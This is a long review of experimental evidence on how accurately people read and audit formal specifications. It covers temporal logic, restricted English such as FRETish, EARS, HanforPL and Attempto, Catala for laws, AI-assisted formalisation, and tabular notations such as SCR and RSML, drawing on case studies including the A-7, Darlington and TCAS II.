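Linear temporal logic is one of the most widely used notations for specifying how systems behave over time. Its operators include G, for "always", and X, for "in the next state". *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) examines how people misunderstand it. The research began after two of the researchers attended a talk about planning for robots. The speaker made a mistake when introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of the subject, noticed it.

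In one study, students who had taken a course on a formal logic and researchers who had used it translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

| Participants | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students in 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers in 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students in 2022 | 24% | 47% |

People made fewer mistakes when reading, as de Moura would expect. Even so, one in seven of the researchers' readings was wrong, and the formulas were much shorter than real specifications. If a researcher misread each formula with a probability of 15%, independently of the others, the chance of reading 20 formulas correctly would be

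```
0.85^20  ≈  4%
```

This calculation exaggerates the problem. Greenman and colleagues chose formulas that had caused confusion among 90 earlier students, so people would presumably misread ordinary formulas less often. But a single important misreading is enough to mislead someone auditing a specification.

In several groups, many mistakes came from this formula about a red light:

```
Red → X(X(X(Red)))
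```

The formula means that if the light is on at the start, it will be on three steps later. Many people read it as a permanent rule that whenever the light is on, it will be on again three steps later. That rule needs a G in front of the formula. Leaving out a G was also the most common mistake when people wrote formulas. A writer who forgets the G gets a rule about only the first moment, and an auditor with the same misconception would read it as the rule the writer intended and approve it.

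Students also often misread "until". In this logic, "x until y" requires y to happen eventually, but half of the students in 2021 and 9 of the 11 in 2022 thought it allowed y never to happen. An auditor with this misconception would not realize that the formula for "the alarm sounds until someone responds" requires someone to respond.

Similar mistakes have appeared in experiments on the Z notation. According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z sometimes replaced logic with the shortcuts people use to interpret ordinary language. When a formula mentioned something from the real world, they relied on what they knew about it. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

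Siu and colleagues also cite a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, in which students on a specification course correctly interpreted Z's symbols 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. The students did best at interpreting symbols, which only requires remembering what each one means.

Congdon worried that people who lack expertise will not find the holes in a specification. These results support him, but they also show that trained people still make many mistakes. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people who were more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was only 0.28. Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of familiarity, though only seven of their participants rated themselves as familiar.

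### How much an approval is worth

Kaufman and Murali's figures make it possible to estimate how much an audit should change anyone's mind. Their programmers approved 74% of the correct postconditions and, since they were right about only 49% of the incorrect ones, 51% of those. If c is the share of specifications that are correct before anyone audits them, then

```
share of approved specifications that are correct  =  0.74c / (0.74c + 0.51(1 − c))
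```

| Correct before the audit | Correct among those approved | Correct among those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 85% | 68% |
| 95% | 97% | 91% |

An approval from an auditor like these programmers adds little information. If 80% of an AI system's specifications are correct, an approval raises the probability that a given specification is correct to 85%, and most of the specifications that the auditor rejects are correct too. A second approval would raise it to 89% if the two auditors made their mistakes independently, but would add less if they tended to make the same mistakes, such as misreading a missing G.

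The estimate assumes that auditors at work perform like the participants, which may be too pessimistic. Each programmer judged ten postconditions in 45 to 60 minutes and faced no consequences for approving a bad one. An auditor who has several hours and knows the system might do much better, but none of these experiments tested that.

Accuracy also depends on people's tendency to approve, which did not appear in every experiment. Siu and colleagues found it in their own results and in their reanalysis of data from Greenman and colleagues, where people judged whether a sequence of events obeys a formula. They report that Vinter found it for Z as well. But in the experiment by Hurley and colleagues, people were about as accurate on rules that allowed a loss as on rules that guaranteed a win. Two of the groups had to draw three plans to approve a rule and only one to reject it, which may have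 discouraged quick approvals. If so, teams could reduce the tendency by making approval take more work than rejection, although doing so didn't significantly improve overall accuracy in this experiment.

### Confidence and mistakes

In these experiments, people's confidence mostly did not indicate whether they were right, so it would be of little use for choosing which specifications to audit a second time. Kaufman and Murali's programmers rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect postconditions. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, people who knew little about formal methods were very slightly more confident when they were right. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods answered slightly more accurately, but they were highly confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

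People who check programs can also be overconfident. In an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents and decided when the resulting software was ready to hand over. Some tasks contained a defect that caused no visible error. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect and gave a rating. Seeing how their earlier software had performed did not noticeably improve their judgement in the next round.

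Overconfidence is therefore no reason to prefer reading code to reading specifications. Low accuracy in reading specifications may not be a reason either, since the 15 professional developers in Lahiri's account judged AI-written code correctly only 40% of the time. The tasks differ too much to compare that figure directly with those for specifications. Among the experiments described here, only Snook's gave one group a specification and a comparable group its program, and he did not ask either group to find faults.

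The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had some idea of how carefully they had worked. Sixteen caught one hidden defect and missed another, and on average they rated themselves about one point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. Asking auditors what they checked may therefore be more useful than asking how sure they are.

### Experts with time to read

Careful expert review can find errors that a proof misses. Reviewers found confirmed errors in 21 of the 300 problems of Wang and colleagues, and a proof revealed an error in one more. There were 14 errors in specifications, including 9 misreadings that both versions of a specification shared and that a proof missed.

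This is better evidence for audits than the results with students and volunteers, but it doesn't measure how many errors the reviewers missed. Kaufman and Murali knew which postconditions were wrong, so they could count how many the programmers missed. Wang and colleagues could count only the errors that somebody found, so we can't tell from their total whether the reviewers caught half of the errors in the specifications or nearly all of them. To measure how many errors expert auditors miss, researchers would have to plant known errors in specifications before the review, and plant matching errors in the programs for a second group to find.

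## Specifications written in restricted natural language

A controlled natural language is a restricted form of English or another ordinary language that a computer can translate into logic. The grammar permits only certain kinds of sentences, and each has one formal meaning, so an auditor can read the sentence without seeing the formula. If this works, the engineers, nurses or lawyers who know what a system should do could audit its specification themselves, and Congdon's worry about people who don't know the notation would matter much less. Putting temporal formulas into English did not make Siu and colleagues' participants more accurate, but that English was a literal rendering of formulas, whereas controlled languages start from the sentences people already write.

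FRET, a requirements tool that NASA developed, has a controlled language called FRETish. One of the agency's own examples pairs a FRETish sentence with its formula:

```
In cruising mode, the autopilot shall always satisfy
    if altitude_hold then maintain_altitude

H (cruising → (altitude_hold → maintain_altitude))
```

FRET divides each sentence into a scope ("in cruising mode"), an optional condition, a component, the word "shall", a timing ("always") and a response. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, explains that the tool stores a ready-made formula for each combination of scope, condition and timing, and fills in the names from the sentence. In these formulas, the operator H means "at every step so far".

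An error in those stored formulas would mislead every reader. *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (Conrad, Titolo and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines the meaning of FRETish in a proof assistant and proves that FRET's formulas agree with the definition. The proof does not cover the field for probabilities that FRETish has since gained. For the rest of the language, it removes the risk that worried de Moura about AI systems' summaries, because no meaning is lost between a FRETish sentence and its formula, though a person can still misunderstand the sentence.

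### A pump and an alarm

Suppose that a pump must stop within 3 seconds of an alarm. EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, which Alistair Mavin and colleagues published in 2009, offers five templates for writing this down. Salari, Enoiu and colleagues, in *An Experiment in Requirements Engineering and Testing using EARS Notation*, describe them as follows, with the pump added here:

| Template | Keyword | The pump requirement |
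|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous | none | The controller shall stop the pump within 3 seconds of an alarm. |
| Event-driven | When | When the alarm sounds, the controller shall stop the pump within 3 seconds. |
| Unwanted behaviour | If, then | If the alarm sounds, then the controller shall stop the pump within 3 seconds. |
| State-driven | While | While the alarm is sounding, the controller shall keep the pump off. |
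| Optional feature | Where | Where the pump has an alarm, the controller shall stop the pump within 3 seconds of it. |

The state-driven version allows no delay and forbids a restart during the alarm. The others allow a delay and do not specify whether a restart is permitted. EARS makes a writer choose between these versions, but it does not attach a formula to the chosen one, and everything after "shall" is ordinary English.

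In FRETish, the requirement becomes:

```
when alarm the controller shall within 3 seconds satisfy pump_off
```

Conrad and colleagues' definition divides time into steps, here of one second each. The requirement applies at each step where the alarm goes from off to on, and at the first step if the alarm is already on. The pump must then be off at that step or at one of the next three. A formula with this meaning, in the kind of logic that FRET uses, is:

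```
starts  =  alarm and not Y(alarm)
H ( O[3,3](starts)  →  O[0,3](pump_off) )
```

Y(p) means that p was true one step ago, and O[a,b](p) means that p was true at some point between a and b steps ago. If the alarm started exactly three steps ago, the pump must have been off at least once since.

"At least once" is much weaker than what the pump's owner probably wants, because the pump may stop for a second and restart while the alarm is still sounding. Leaving out "within 3 seconds" would weaken the requirement further. FRETish would then assume "eventually", so a pump that stopped an hour later would comply. Beginning the sentence with "in automatic mode" would also mean that the pump never had to stop if the controller left that mode two seconds after the alarm.

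A pattern language is a list of ready-made sentences with gaps for the names. The one that Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, examined is called HanforPL, and it has at least two patterns that seem to suit the pump:

```
it is always the case that if alarm holds,
    then pump_off holds after at most 3 seconds
it is always the case that once alarm becomes satisfied,
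    pump_off holds after at most 3 seconds
```

The first applies at every moment of the alarm, and the second only when the alarm goes from off to on. These small differences in wording decide which behaviour is acceptable:

| What happens | FRETish, "when alarm" | HanforPL, "if alarm holds" | HanforPL, "once alarm becomes satisfied" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump stops after 2 seconds and stays off | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
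| The pump stops for a second, then runs through another minute of alarm | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| The alarm is already on when the system starts, and the pump never stops | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

Only the middle sentence forbids both kinds of bad behaviour, and it still lets the pump run for up to 3 seconds at a time between brief stops. A customer could easily approve any of the three as a fair statement of the original wish.

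### Whether readers understand the sentence as the formula does

People often report that controlled languages are clear. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) describes work with an industrial partner on the requirements for an aircraft engine controller. The partner found the FRETish versions "much more clear" than the originals, and said the tool was useful because it forces people to think about what a requirement means. Much of the detail in the new requirements came from discussions with the partner, which may have helped as much as the notation. None of this shows that the partner understood a sentence to have exactly the meaning FRET assigns it. Giannakopoulou and colleagues noticed that developers at first needed help with the finer points of FRETish's fields, but soon became effective because their requirements followed recurring patterns.

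Henkel and colleagues tested understanding directly by showing people a HanforPL sentence and a diagram of one or more signals switching between true and false over a few seconds. Participants had to decide whether the behaviour in the diagram satisfied the sentence, and a program determined the right answer from the formula. The survey had 68 questions, with four diagrams for each of 17 patterns. The researchers analysed the answers of 36 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers.

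The 26 who had no training in HanforPL answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the 10 who had some answered 79%, where guessing would score 50%. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen many questions because they expected the wording to confuse people, so these averages understate how well people read ordinary requirements. Almost everyone (99%) understood "it is always the case that R holds". Other phrases did much worse:

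| Phrase | What the formula says | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| "once R becomes satisfied, …" | Nothing is required if R is true from the start | 11–17% |
| "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second" | S may already be true when R becomes true | 47% |
| "R holds after at most 2 seconds" | R must stay true from then on | 53% |
| "if R holds, then S holds as well" | S may be true without R | 64% |
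| "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second" | S may be true only briefly | 89% |

The third and fifth phrases both contain the words "holds after at most", but only the third requires the signal to stay true. Henkel and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to an oversight by the people who extended the language.

For an audit, it matters in which direction a reader is wrong. Let "reading" be the set of behaviours that the auditor thinks a sentence allows, "meaning" the set that its formula allows, and W the set that users would accept. Then

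```
the auditor approves the sentence when     reading ⊆ W
the sentence keeps bad behaviour out when  meaning ⊆ W
```

An auditor who thinks a sentence is stricter than it is may let bad behaviour through by approving it. If the auditor thinks it is looser than it is, approval still rules out bad behaviour, because the sentence allows nothing that the auditor hasn't accepted. All but one of the misreadings behind the wrong answers in the table make the sentence stricter than its formula. The exception is "R holds after at most 2 seconds", which nearly half the participants took to let R become false again. Many participants thought that a response has to come after its trigger, that a signal which starts out true counts as having become true, and that S is not allowed without R. An auditor with the second misconception would approve the last pump sentence believing that it covers an alarm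 that is on from the start. The auditor would be wrong about that tool but right about FRETish, which does count such an alarm.

Experience in formal logic was the strongest predictor of a good score, with a correlation of 0.65. Experience in requirements engineering had a weak correlation of 0.23, which was not statistically significant. When asked whether S may be true without R, 73% of the people with some training in logic answered correctly, compared with only 17% of those with little or none. The second group had only six people, but it is the group that a language for non-specialists should help most.

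Henkel and colleagues did not test a group that read the formulas, so their study cannot show whether people understand the English better than the logic behind it. Their sentences also used letters instead of naming things such as pumps and alarms, and real requirements are more complicated. They conclude that people can understand HanforPL without training, and they propose adding words such as "immediately" and "persistently" to the misleading patterns. Such a correction would improve every specification later written in the pattern language, although longer sentences may be harder to read.

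### Choosing between templates

Someone has to write a requirement in restricted language before anyone can audit it in that form. Salari and colleagues gave ten people a 10-minute introduction to EARS and an hour to rewrite three requirements. Four participants were engineers at a large automation company, and six were researchers and managers. All ten used the ubiquitous template for a requirement about user accounts. For a requirement to warn users about malware, five used the event-driven template and five used the unwanted-behaviour one. The third requirement was "Only authorised devices are allowed to connect into the ICS network", where ICS stands for industrial control system. Six people used the unwanted-behaviour template, four the event-driven one, three the state-driven one and one the ubiquitous one, with some using several.

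Salari and colleagues see this variety as an acceptable degree of flexibility. They also report that incompleteness was the most common problem, and one of their own examples shows how serious it can be. They based tests of the third requirement on this version:

```
When the device is authorised, the system shall grant access to the device.
```

The original requires every device that connects to be authorised. The rewritten sentence requires only that authorised devices can connect, so a system that admitted every device would satisfy it. The researchers tested an unauthorised device and the program refused it, but the EARS sentence does not require that refusal. The first requirement was that each account should be "uniquely identified to a user", but their version requires only that the system identify the user, which loses the uniqueness.

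Both new sentences are easier to read than the originals, but both change the meaning. The experiment involved only writing, so it doesn't show how many auditors would notice the changes. To notice them, a reader would need to keep asking what the sentence permits, as in the capture-the-flag experiments.

### Attempto Controlled English

Attempto Controlled English covers far more of English than FRETish or a list of patterns. *A Multilingual Semantic Wiki Based on Attempto Controlled English and Grammatical Framework* (2013) describes it as a general-purpose language, based on first-order logic, that its developers originally designed for software specifications. Fixed rules determine a single interpretation for each sentence.

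Kuhn (2009), in *How to Evaluate Controlled Natural Languages*, tested whether people interpret controlled sentences in the same way. Some earlier tests asked people to match a controlled sentence with its paraphrase in ordinary English. Kuhn objected that people might match the wording without understanding it, or misunderstand both sentences in the same way. He instead showed participants small diagrams, such as people with arrows showing who sees whom, and asked whether each sentence was true of the diagram.

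Fifteen people who were not experts in formal languages classified 40 sentences. The only explanation of Attempto they received was that "something" can refer to people as well as objects. They got 85% of their decisions right and took an average of 21 seconds for each. Many mistakes involved a few logical words. People often rejected a true sentence with "or" when "and" would have described the diagram more precisely. They also took "nothing but presents" to imply at least one present, but in logic the phrase is also true of someone who has nothing.

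A later experiment compared Attempto with two formal languages for describing how software is organised, Prolog and SOUL. Kuhn and Bergel (2013), in *Verifiable Source Code Documentation in Controlled Natural Language*, used sentences such as these, which mean the same:

```
Attempto:  Every component that uses a legacy-component is a core-component.
Prolog:    is_core_component(x) :- is_component(x), is_legacy_component(y), uses(x,y).
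```

Twenty graduates and advanced undergraduates in software engineering spent up to 10 minutes learning each language and then judged ten statements in it against a diagram.

| | Attempto | Prolog | SOUL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 10 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Time to learn and answer | about 9 minutes | about 12 minutes | about 12 minutes |

More than half of the participants had used a language like Prolog, but only 30% had used one like Attempto, so prior experience can't explain the result. Kuhn and Bergel also cite an experiment in which 64 people with no higher education in computer science or logic classified more than 90% of Attempto sentences correctly and did better than they did with a comparable logic language. *A Brief State of the Art for Ontology Authoring* (2014) reports that Kuhn compared Attempto with a simplified form of Manchester OWL, a notation for defining concepts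 and the relations between them.

These are the best results for restricted English. Siu and colleagues found that English made no difference, but their task was different. Kuhn's participants judged whether a sentence was true of a situation they were shown, whereas Siu and colleagues' participants had to think of situations themselves. Kuhn's diagrams also didn't change over time, and timing caused many of the errors in Henkel and colleagues' study. Restricted English therefore seems to help people understand what a sentence says about a given case, but there is much less evidence that it helps them find the bad cases a sentence allows.

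One of Kuhn and Bergel's example sentences requires every method (a named piece of a program) that acquires a certain lock to also release it. This sentence is easy to understand, but a method that releases the lock before acquiring it also meets this requirement, and could leave other parts of the program waiting forever.

Long sentences can be hard to read even in correct English. Kuhn and Bergel found that their questions about a program contained many clauses beginning with "that", so they shortened the questions by defining phrases such as "method of". They state in a separate sentence that anything "defined by something that belongs to Y" is a method of Y. The shorter questions are easier to read, but the reader has to know or look up what "method of" covers.

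*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) reports that FRETish does not support first-order temporal logic, which can express conditions on every item of some kind. In a case study of an inspection rover, the researchers added variables to seven requirements to represent "every" or "some", and defined those variables in another language, so an auditor can't rely on the requirement sentences alone. FRET also lets users arrange requirements as parents and children, but *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) explains that this arrangement is purely organisational, so satisfying the children does not necessarily satisfy the parent.

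### Rules beside the statute

Law is unusual because its authoritative text already exists in ordinary language, so an auditor doesn't have to guess what somebody wanted. *Catala* (2021) introduces a programming language for laws that contain calculations, such as tax rules. Programmers place a piece of code beside each paragraph of the statute, so a lawyer can compare the two.

Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions elsewhere. One paragraph might set a benefit at 100 euros a month, and a later one might reduce it to nothing for people who live abroad. In most programming languages, the programmer combines these into one condition, which no longer resembles either paragraph. Catala uses a logic of defaults and priorities, in which a general rule applies unless an exception overrides it, so each paragraph can keep its own code. The language's designers proved with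 F* that their method of translating Catala programs into a simpler language preserves the programs' meaning.

Catala saves the auditor the work of finding which lines of code correspond to which rule, but it doesn't make the specification short. A tax code, like the payroll of the French railway, consists mostly of rules, and the program contains all of them. The designers also want citizens to be able to audit the code, a more ambitious goal than helping lawyers and programmers review it together. When a paragraph of the law is ambiguous, the programmer still has to decide what it means, and the code beside it contains that decision.

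### Controlled sentences written by AI systems

AI systems can also write the controlled sentences. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues built ARTEMIS (*Automating Requirements Formalization*, 2026), a tool in which a language model translates an ordinary requirement into FRETish or a pattern language and a fixed procedure then produces the formula. They tested it on 218 real requirements for systems including medical ventilators, aircraft and robots. They counted an attempt as successful if at least one of the model's ten suggestions matched an interpretation that experts considered plausible.

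ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as the best method that produced formulas directly when both used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1.43 times as accurate with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One of the competing methods gave the model the same templates written as formulas, so the English form itself seems to help. But on 101 requirements that one competing tool could not handle, ARTEMIS succeeded with only 61% using Gemini and 27% using GPT-4.1. Even when allowed up to 1,000 suggestions for each requirement, Gemini found no plausible version of 14% of them. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

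*Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, by Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, collects results for other tools that translate requirements into formal specifications. One tool converted 71% of a set of car requirements from Bosch, and another translated English into temporal logic with 94.4% accuracy. The tests used different requirements and definitions of success, so the figures don't show which tool is best.

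An auditor can't tell from a success rate per ten suggestions whether a particular sentence is right, and wrong suggestions can look very similar to the right one. For a requirement about an autopilot, ARTEMIS suggested both "upon limit" and "whenever limit". The first applies when a sensor reading goes over its limit, and the second at every step while it stays over. Experts who listed every reasonable interpretation of the requirements found as many as 64 for a single ventilator requirement. An auditor who sees only one of the 64 may well find it reasonable and not realise there were others.

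ARTEMIS asks its user to accept or reject short examples of behaviour. In tests it needed at most 11 examples per requirement, but the "user" was a program that answered according to an expert's specification, so it made no mistakes. Human participants in a study by Henkel and colleagues also judged examples of behaviour, and were wrong about a quarter of the time, though they compared each example with a sentence somebody else had written rather than with what they wanted themselves.

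## Specifications written as tables and diagrams

The reader of a sentence in restricted English has to work out which situations it covers, and can easily overlook one, as the pump requirement showed. Tabular notations list the situations and give a result for each. Suppose that a reactor has to shut down if its water pressure is too low or too high, and that an operator who is starting it up can turn a key to override the low-pressure shutdown. With invented limits, the table might be:

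| Row | Water pressure | Override key | Shut down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 60 bar | off | yes |
| 2 | below 60 bar | on | no |
| 3 | 60 to 100 bar | on or off | no |
| 4 | above 100 bar | on or off | yes |

An engineer can audit this table one row at a time. To check row 2, the engineer only has to decide whether the reactor should keep running at low pressure while the key is on. That requires knowledge of the plant, but not of logic or the other rows.

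Reading the rows separately is safe only if exactly one row applies in every situation, and a program can check that. If c₁ to cₙ are the conditions of the n rows, then

```
coverage:     c₁ or c₂ or … or cₙ   is always true
no conflict:  cᵢ and cⱼ             is never true, for any two different rows i and j
```

If row 3 covered only pressures above 60 bar, no row would apply at exactly 60, and the coverage check would fail. If row 4 started at 100 bar instead of just above it, rows 3 and 4 would both apply at exactly 100 and give opposite results.

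A table that passes both checks is right exactly when each of its rows is right. A list of properties doesn't have this advantage, because a property may be missing even if every listed one is right.

The checks can't find a wrong entry. They ignore the last column, so all 16 ways of filling it in pass, including the one that never shuts the reactor down. The table would also pass if its lower limit should have been 80 bar. The checks also can't find a missing column. If the reactor also has to shut down when its coolant gets too hot, this table is incomplete even though it covers every combination of pressure and key.

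### The A-7 flight program

In the late 1970s, the US Naval Research Laboratory set out to rebuild the flight program of the Navy's A-7 aircraft, which handled navigation and calculated when to release weapons. Heninger (1980) explains in *Specifying Software Requirements for Complex Systems* that the existing program had no requirements document. All the available documents were partly inaccurate, people gave different answers to the same question, and the team could settle some questions only by experimenting with the system.

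The team first described the program's functions in prose, but the prose didn't reveal gaps and contradictions, so the team invented tables for the purpose. Heninger developed the approach with David Parnas and others, and it became known as Software Cost Reduction (SCR). Each row of an SCR table stands for one or more modes, which are named states of the system, and each column stands for a result.

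One of Heninger's tables defines the aircraft's magnetic heading. When the inertial sensors have failed, the heading is a calculated angle unless the sensors' switch is off, in which case it is 0, or north. Heninger shows that exactly one of these two conditions always holds. Judging whether 0 is the right entry is harder. A different part of the document, which describes the switch, says that the program also reads it as off while it is between two positions. An auditor therefore has to decide whether the heading may jump to north whenever a pilot turns the switch after the sensors have failed, and nothing in the cell would prompt them to consider this.

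Even with tables, the specification had 500 pages, while the program's roughly 12,000 instructions would fill 240 pages at 50 lines a page. But the specification also described 70 inputs, 95 outputs and the hardware, which a reviewer of the code would need to know about too, and it replaced several shelves of older documentation.

People who knew the aircraft could correct at least some of this material. The team listed assumptions it thought would always be true of the system, and at a meeting, maintenance engineers and programmers rejected all but four. The assumptions were plain statements rather than tables, such as that the computer handles only one target at a time.

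### What two review teams missed

Two teams, one of computer scientists from the laboratory and one of the engineers who maintained the program, later reviewed a revised version of the A-7 document. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, then ran a program that applied the two checks to the document's tables.

| | Tables of conditions | Tables of changes between modes |
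|---|---|---|
| Size | 36 tables, 98 rows | 3 tables, 700 rows |
| Missing cases | 17 | not checked |
| Conflicts | 0 | 57 |
| Time for the two checks | 30 seconds | 170 seconds |

The program also reported two missing cases that were not errors, and a few of the 57 conflicts probably involve events that can't happen. Both reviews had missed the rest.

Nine of the missing cases arose because a variable had three values, for before, during and after an operation called slewing, and the tables left out "during". Heitmeyer and colleagues explain that readers can find a conflict by looking at the table, but can find a missing case only if they know every value a variable can take. The document listed those values elsewhere or not at all. An omission is therefore hard to see even in a table unless the possible values are listed beside it.

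Many of the conflicts came from the prose documents behind the tables. In one conflict, an event that occurs between 70 and 80 degrees of latitude could switch the navigation system to either of two modes. Translating the prose into tables left the ambiguity in place but allowed a program to find it.

This comparison favors the program because it counts only errors that the program can detect. Heitmeyer and colleagues do not count the wrong entries that the reviewers found or missed, although only people who knew the aircraft could have found them.

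### The Darlington shutdown systems

Reviewers of the software that shuts down the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada made these checks by hand, on documents that weighed 40 kilograms. They also compared the tables of requirements with specifications of the code, so they were doing verification as well as validation. Parnas observed that they spent too much time and energy on simple properties such as coverage, which distracted them from "more difficult, safety-relevant issues".

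Heitmeyer and colleagues put the cost of certifying the software at several million dollars in one passage and at more than $40 million in another. Both figures cover much more than reading tables, so neither shows what auditing the requirements alone would cost. Heitmeyer and Labaw report in *Consistency Checks for SCR-Style Requirements Specifications* (1993) that participants interviewed afterwards had a strongly negative view of the review work.

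Darlington is therefore weak evidence that tables are easy to audit. It is better evidence that a team should run the mechanical checks before the review, so that reviewers can concentrate on the entries.

### TCAS II and its reviewers

TCAS II is a system that helps commercial aircraft avoid collisions. Nancy Leveson's research group specified its requirements in a language called RSML, which combines diagrams of states with what the group calls AND/OR tables. In that form, the condition for shutting down the reactor becomes:

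| Shut down if | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure is below 60 bar | T | * |
| Override key is on | F | * |
| Pressure is above 100 bar | * | T |

T means true, F means false, and an asterisk means that the condition doesn't matter. A column holds if all its entries match, and the reactor shuts down if any column holds. An engineer can audit each column separately by asking whether the reactor should shut down in the situation it describes.

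This layout is more compact than the four-row table, but it hides omissions. If column B were missing, the reactor would keep running at high pressure, and the table would have no visible gap. A program has to check more than one table to detect such omissions. A tool for RSML checks that the specification gives a response to every possible event and that no event can lead to two different states. Heitmeyer and colleagues report that the tool found errors in the TCAS II requirements that an extensive manual review had missed.

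Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson report in *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages* that when people read the TCAS II specification, most of the errors came from internal events, signals that one part of the specification sends to another to control the order in which things happen. Reviewers also had trouble agreeing on what the state changes meant. Leveson's group left internal events out of its next language, SpecTRM-RL.

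In the group's experience, human experts find the most significant errors and omissions, and engineers don't trust an analysis of a model unless they can check for themselves that it matches the system they meant to design. The group also reports that engineers found AND/OR tables readable and easy to learn. These are the notation designers' recollections, without counts of errors or hours, so they show that domain experts can take part in such a review but not how well they do it.

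### Twelve readers and six features

Zimmerman and colleagues asked 12 graduate students, six in computer science and six in aeronautics, to answer questions about small specifications of aerospace systems. The students had read a short introduction to state machines, which describe a system as a set of states and the changes between them. The experiment compared versions of the same specification that differed in one feature at a time.

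In one part of the study, the students saw the conditions that determine an aircraft's speed mode during a climb as English text, AND/OR tables, logic gate diagrams and logical formulas. Nine of the 12 ranked the tables as the most readable, and seven ranked the formulas as the least readable. The English text came second overall.

The students' accuracy differed much less across the four notations than their preferences did. They generally did very well with all four, and mistakes clustered only in a task that asked them to add a mode to the formulas. Four students got it wrong, mainly because they mismatched brackets, which is a difficulty in writing formulas rather than auditing them.

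In other parts of the experiment, the students often preferred a version that they couldn't use correctly.

| Feature | What the students preferred | How they did |
|---|---|---|
| Internal events | 7 of 12 ranked the version with events as more readable | 11 of 12 could not edit it correctly |
| Hierarchy (states grouped inside larger states) | All 12 found it easier to read than a version without groups | Half misread it without noticing, and did not make the same errors with the other version |

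In a hierarchy, a traffic light's green, yellow and red states might sit inside a state called "on". One arrow from "on" to "off" then replaces an arrow from each colour. The diagram is tidier, but the reader has to remember that the arrow applies to every state inside "on".

The aeronautics students, who resemble the stakeholders for such systems, did at least as well as the others. When a table described the whole state machine, they answered every question correctly, while computer science students made most of their mistakes on those questions. But the aeronautics students took almost four hours to finish, compared with about three for the computer scientists. Zimmerman and colleagues did not time each notation separately, so the experiment can't show whether tables are faster to read. The experiment had 12 participants, and they call the results preliminary. Leveson's group designed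 AND/OR tables, although the researchers say they did not set out to show that their own languages were better.

The questions tested whether the students could find and apply a rule, not whether they could find a fault in the specification. The speed-mode specification appears to contain a fault. It requires the Default mode whenever the flight management system is in Lateral Only mode, and the Max Climb mode whenever Max Climb is requested, so it requires two modes at once when both conditions hold. The aircraft may make this combination impossible, but nothing in the specification rules it out. The conflict check would have detected the overlap in any of the four notations, once a program could read them.

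### Diagrams added to a textual notation

B is a formal notation based on logic and set theory, and UML is the standard set of diagrams for software designs. UML-B adds pieces of B to UML diagrams. In *Experimental Comparison of the Comprehensibility of a UML-based Formal Specification*, Razali, Snook and colleagues (2007) tested whether a UML-B specification is easier to understand than one written in B alone. Snook, who also ran the earlier experiment with Z and Java, helped to develop UML-B.

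The 41 participants were computer science and software engineering students. In the first session, 21 of them read a UML-B specification and 20 read the same specification in B. In the second, each group switched notation and read about a different system. Differences in ability between the groups matter less in this crossover design because every participant tries both notations. The UML-B version of each system had three diagrams with some B text, and the B version had five pages of text. The students had 35 minutes to answer five questions, which included explaining symbols, relating the specification to the real system and changing the specification.

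| | UML-B | B |
|---|---|---|
| Marks per minute, all questions | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Marks per minute, changing the specification | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Found it easy or very easy, out of 34 | 15 | 23 |
| Preferred it, out of 34 | 10 | 15 |

Both differences in marks per minute were statistically significant, even though the students had spent nine hours learning B and only one learning UML-B. But Razali and colleagues published only these rates, so their results don't show whether a higher rate came from more accurate answers or only from faster ones. The distinction matters for an audit, because reading faster doesn't help if the reader misses a fault.

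The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Razali and colleagues estimate UML-B's advantage at 0.01 to 0.16 marks per minute for overall understanding and 0.03 to 0.50 for making changes, so the true advantage could be close to zero. They conclude from the upper ends that UML-B could be up to 16% easier to understand overall and up to 50% easier to change, but marks per minute are not percentages.

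More students preferred the text. Some complained that UML-B scattered information across several diagrams, whereas B kept it in one sequence. The students were also more used to B, which may explain the preference. Preference was again a poor guide to performance. Of the eight students who had missed the UML-B lecture, seven scored faster with UML-B, but five of the eight preferred B.

The choice between two kinds of diagram may matter less. *Comparing Comprehensibility of Modelling Languages for Specifying Behavioural Requirements* (2015) found no significant difference in how well 22 students understood diagrams of message sequences and diagrams of states.

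### When the table gets too large

A table gets harder to audit as it covers more conditions. Ten true-or-false conditions have 1,024 combinations. An entry such as "on or off" can merge many of them, but large tables are still long. One of the three mode tables for the A-7 filled more than 14 pages. An auditor can still read its rows one at a time, but has to check hundreds of them with the same care.

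Specifiers can shorten tables by naming recurring conditions. The A-7 document has more than 200 such names, and readers have to look up each one they find in a cell. Given the choice, 11 of Zimmerman and colleagues' 12 students used a version without such names, although 11 also found the version with names easier to edit. The students complained about turning pages to find out how an input affected the system. Grouping states also shortens a specification, but half the students misread the groups. Both methods shorten the text by moving part of each cell's meaning elsewhere, which weakens the main reason for using a table.

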